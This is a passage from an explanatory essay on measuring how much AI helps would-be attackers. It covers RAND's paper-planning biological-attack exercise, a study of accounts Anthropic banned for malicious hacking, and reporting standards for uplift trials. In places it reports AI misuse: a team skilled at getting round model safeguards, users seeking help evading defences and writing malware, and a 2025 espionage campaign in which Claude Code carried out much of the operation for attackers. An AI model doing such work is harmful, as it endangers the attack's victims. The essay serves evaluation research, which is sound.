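*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early RAND exercise in which 15 teams of three researchers pretended to be groups such as a doomsday cult and planned a biological attack on paper. They had seven weeks and up to 80 hours each. Four teams had only the internet, and the others also had one of two language models from the summer of 2023. Experts rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

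The main comparison covered 12 teams. Those with AI averaged 3.30 points and those without it 3.52 (p = .64). A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% interval for AI's effect from about −1.2 to 0.8 points. The models are long out of date, so the result is mostly of historical interest, but the exercise still shows some difficulties of using stand-ins for real misusers.

One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario. No real group would write a plan contesting its own aims. The team scored lower than both AI teams with the same scenario, and Mouton and colleagues think its objection may have been related to its lower score. Without that scenario, the AI teams' average deficit would grow from 0.22 points to 0.56. With so few teams, one team that rejects its scenario can noticeably change the result.

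The make-up of the teams seemed to matter more than access to AI. Two extra teams with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 2.12 and 1.25. A third extra team, skilled at getting round the models' safeguards, had the highest score, 5.24. But its members hardly used that skill and succeeded mainly by reading scientific papers carefully. Its score is also somewhat inflated because experts did not discuss its plan together, a step that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar deduction, the team would not have ranked first.

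Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers. One of the models also refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users went back to the internet. Walsh objected that RAND had overstated its conclusion about the risk of an attack, because the exercise tested only whether people could write a plan. That criticism is fair and also applies to later planning studies.

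### Records of real misuse

AI companies have records of people who appear to be real attackers. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They matched each user's requests to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

In these records, 84.4% of the users sought help with evading defences. Evasion is a large part of real attacks, but a volunteer in a trial can ignore it when nobody is trying to catch her. About two-thirds of the users used AI to write malware, but only 6.5% used it to move between machines inside a network they had broken into. A trial that gave equal weight to every stage of an attack would therefore poorly reflect how these people used Claude.

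The records also suggest that skill may not be the best way to choose proxies. Users' assessed skill correlated only .28 with the rest of Anthropic's risk score, which combines signs of intent, the model's potential contribution and the possible damage. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled users used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Guru and colleagues conclude that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift AI might give someone. But the records can't show uplift, because they don't include similar people working without AI. Claude also graded skill from users' prompts and tools, so a beginner who pastes in someone else's code might look more expert than he is.

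The study includes only Claude accounts that Anthropic detected and banned, and whose activity left enough detail for the researchers to map the user's techniques. It therefore misses people who used another company's model or ran one on their own computer, and those who disguised their purpose well. It probably also over-represents heavy users, who leave more detail. Imprisoned burglars are a similar sample, since the police caught all of them.

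These filters also affect trends. The share of users with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers are using AI for more dangerous work, but accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise. If Anthropic got better at finding serious attackers, the share could have risen without any change in what attackers do.

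In an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025, the attackers gave Claude Code general directions, and it carried out much of the operation itself. The attackers kept control of important decisions, including the final removal of stolen data, and had built the software that let the agent link the stages of the attack. They still had to work hard, but much of that work went into preparing the system. A trial that gave volunteers a ready-made agent would miss this preparation.

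Records and trials are most useful together. Researchers could use the records to choose realistic tasks and to see how people respond to refusals, then measure uplift on harmless versions of those tasks in a randomised trial. The participants would still be volunteers, but their tasks would resemble those that real attackers ask for help with.

### What reports should state

Researchers can't remove all these differences, so readers need to know which ones remain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends replacing the label "human uplift study" with a description of the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison. For example, a developer might write that its trial estimates how a named model without safeguards, compared with internet search, affects whether undergraduates with no laboratory training can complete a harmless task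 in eight weeks.

The report should describe the threat separately. STREAM asks developers to state which actors and misuse they are worried about, why the test is relevant, and how it differs from real conditions. For uplift studies, it also asks how researchers recruited participants and defined terms such as "novice". *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* goes further and argues that the threat model should determine what counts as success. For example, if the worry is a lone beginner with few resources, volunteers should work alone with limited supplies.

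STREAM's advice on reporting uplift studies doesn't mention pay, although its template for human baselines includes any performance incentives. This gap is surprising, given how much incentives can matter by STREAM's own account. Reports should give the hourly rate, the size of each bonus and what people had to do to earn it. They should also say how many people in each group stopped early, when they stopped, and how many attempts they had made. Readers could then judge whether the result looks more like the first invented trial or the second.

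Ratios need care when hardly anyone succeeds without AI. If the unaided success rate is zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a sign that AI has given people a new ability and deserves the highest scrutiny. But a small control group can have no successes by chance. If 2% of people could succeed unaided, a group of 30 would have no successes about 55% of the time. Participants in the control group who give up make this even more likely, so a report should always give the number of successes beside the ratio.

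Vaccaro and colleagues also want researchers to use equivalence tests before claiming that a model adds nothing important. In an uplift study, a passed test would still apply only to people about as persistent as the volunteers. In the second invented trial, a developer that had set its limit at 15 points could correctly report that the volunteers' uplift of 10 was below it, even though determined actors gained 19.
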